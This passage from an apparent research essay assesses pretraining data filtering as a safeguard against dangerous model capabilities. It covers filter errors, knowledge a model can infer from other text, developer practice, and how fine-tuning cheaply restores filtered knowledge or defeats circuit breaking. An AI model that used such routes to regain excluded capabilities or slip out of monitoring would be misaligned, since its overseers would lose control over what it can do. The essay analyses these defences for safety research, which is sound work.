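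An Anthropic employee who works on preventing misuse has since explained why the company decided not to rely on filtering training data for chemical and biological weapons. Removing only weapons-specific text had a fairly small effect, and removing enough to matter would probably have made the models much less useful for science. The company also expected models to do more of their own research with tools. It prefers classifiers that check the model's inputs and outputs. The employee gave no figures, so it is hard to tell how good the filters were, and left open whether filtering might suit other material that few legitimate users need, such as papers on controlling AI.

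By that standard, institutions are a bad subject to exclude. Virology matters to a small group of specialists, but nearly every business that buys an AI agent needs it to understand contracts, invoices and who approves what.

Filters also make mistakes, and developers can't easily find those mistakes without training a model. Chen and colleagues' most accurate classifier, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.96 out of 1 on artificial test documents. When they added it as a second stage after a smaller classifier, a model trained on the filtered data knew slightly more about weapons than one trained without any filter. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the test documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists other difficulties, including the many languages of the web, cultural bias in judging what is harmful, and the fact that harm depends on context.

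Even a perfect filter leaves in whatever a model can infer from the remaining text. A reader of O'Brien's announcement of the biology results objected that a model with no text about bombs might still work out how to build one from general physics and chemistry, if the question described the device without naming it. Treutlein and colleagues' experiments showed a mild version of this in training. The effect can be measured in Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, which learn from protein sequences as language models learn from text. Enlarging a model from 8 million to 3 billion parameters improved its predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins. A model trained without viral proteins improved 36% as much from the same enlargement (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%), and it must have learned this from the proteins of other organisms.

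The damage was also uneven. Most of it was to predictions for retroviruses, while predictions for the family that includes influenza hardly changed. A developer who looked only at the average would have thought the filter worked for influenza too.

### What official reports and developers say about filtering

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better against capabilities that depend on broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. Like O'Brien and colleagues, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts technical knowledge with toxicity. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also lists niche scientific topics among the poor candidates for filtering, and reports that one attempt at filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. That paper leaves open what happens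 when harmful and useful skills are closely intertwined, as in computer security.

Knowledge of institutions is a broad domain, which is a reason to exclude it, but it is at least as intertwined with useful skills as knowledge of hacking is.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a more hopeful view of building safeguards into pretraining data, though it describes the experiments as expensive, error-prone and slow. It suggests that developers should share filters for material such as bioweapon protocols, because no developer benefits from training on it. That reason would not apply to commercial law, which developers can benefit from including.

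Developers' practice varies. Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, wrote its framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI. In it, Tse and colleagues call filtering one of the most durable defences available for open weights. They add that filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone feeds in, and they recommend several layers of defence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, likewise warns that online retrieval limits what training-time measures can guarantee. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter for personal data and sexually explicit content, and a commitment to add filters for individual harms.

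Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing hacking material from both the training text and the simulated environments in which the model practised, according to AsiaOne. Its stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability. That goal is more modest than making a model that can't hack, and a score of 81% on Moonshot's own test is compatible with it. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the announcement was a launch post, not a technical report. O'Brien considers the reduction weak and complains that the headlines didn't convey this.

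### Relying on exclusion as models improve

In one respect, exclusion gets stronger as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that larger language models lost more from filtering, and Maiwald and colleagues found the same for proteins. Undoing the filter also took more computation in larger models. Restoring a protein model with 3 billion parameters took at least 350 times as much as restoring one with 35 million, although the larger model is only about 85 times the size. Because the knowledge is missing from the weights, exclusion also keeps working when a user removes the model's refusals or a system hides its intentions. If the model has to get the knowledge from outside, people have a chance to restrict or monitor its access. Even a delay of some months can help a bank that is fixing its identity checks.

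However, even the most expensive of those restorations cost about $80 in computing time. The abilities that make a model dangerous enough to restrict are also largely the ones that let it learn from documents. A model that can plan a long fraud can probably also read a manual, keep notes and work out what to search for next. As models learn more reliably from each document, the friction falls. Developers are working hard on this because their customers want agents that can start work in an unfamiliar company, and nobody has a comparable commercial reason to preserve the friction.

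O'Brien now holds that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will fail as capabilities improve, and worries that companies treat it as a robust solution. O'Brien thinks a robust solution would also stop a model from reasoning about the subject when it appears in the context. Circuit breaking, the extra safeguard that O'Brien and colleagues tested against the abstracts, was a step in this direction. It trains a model so that text on a chosen subject disrupts its internal processing, but none of the models withstood fine-tuning and an abstract together. For weapons biology, better versions of this may be worth pursuing. For institutions, the method is unattractive even if it works, because a model that can't make sense of a contract it has just read would be useless to potential buyers.
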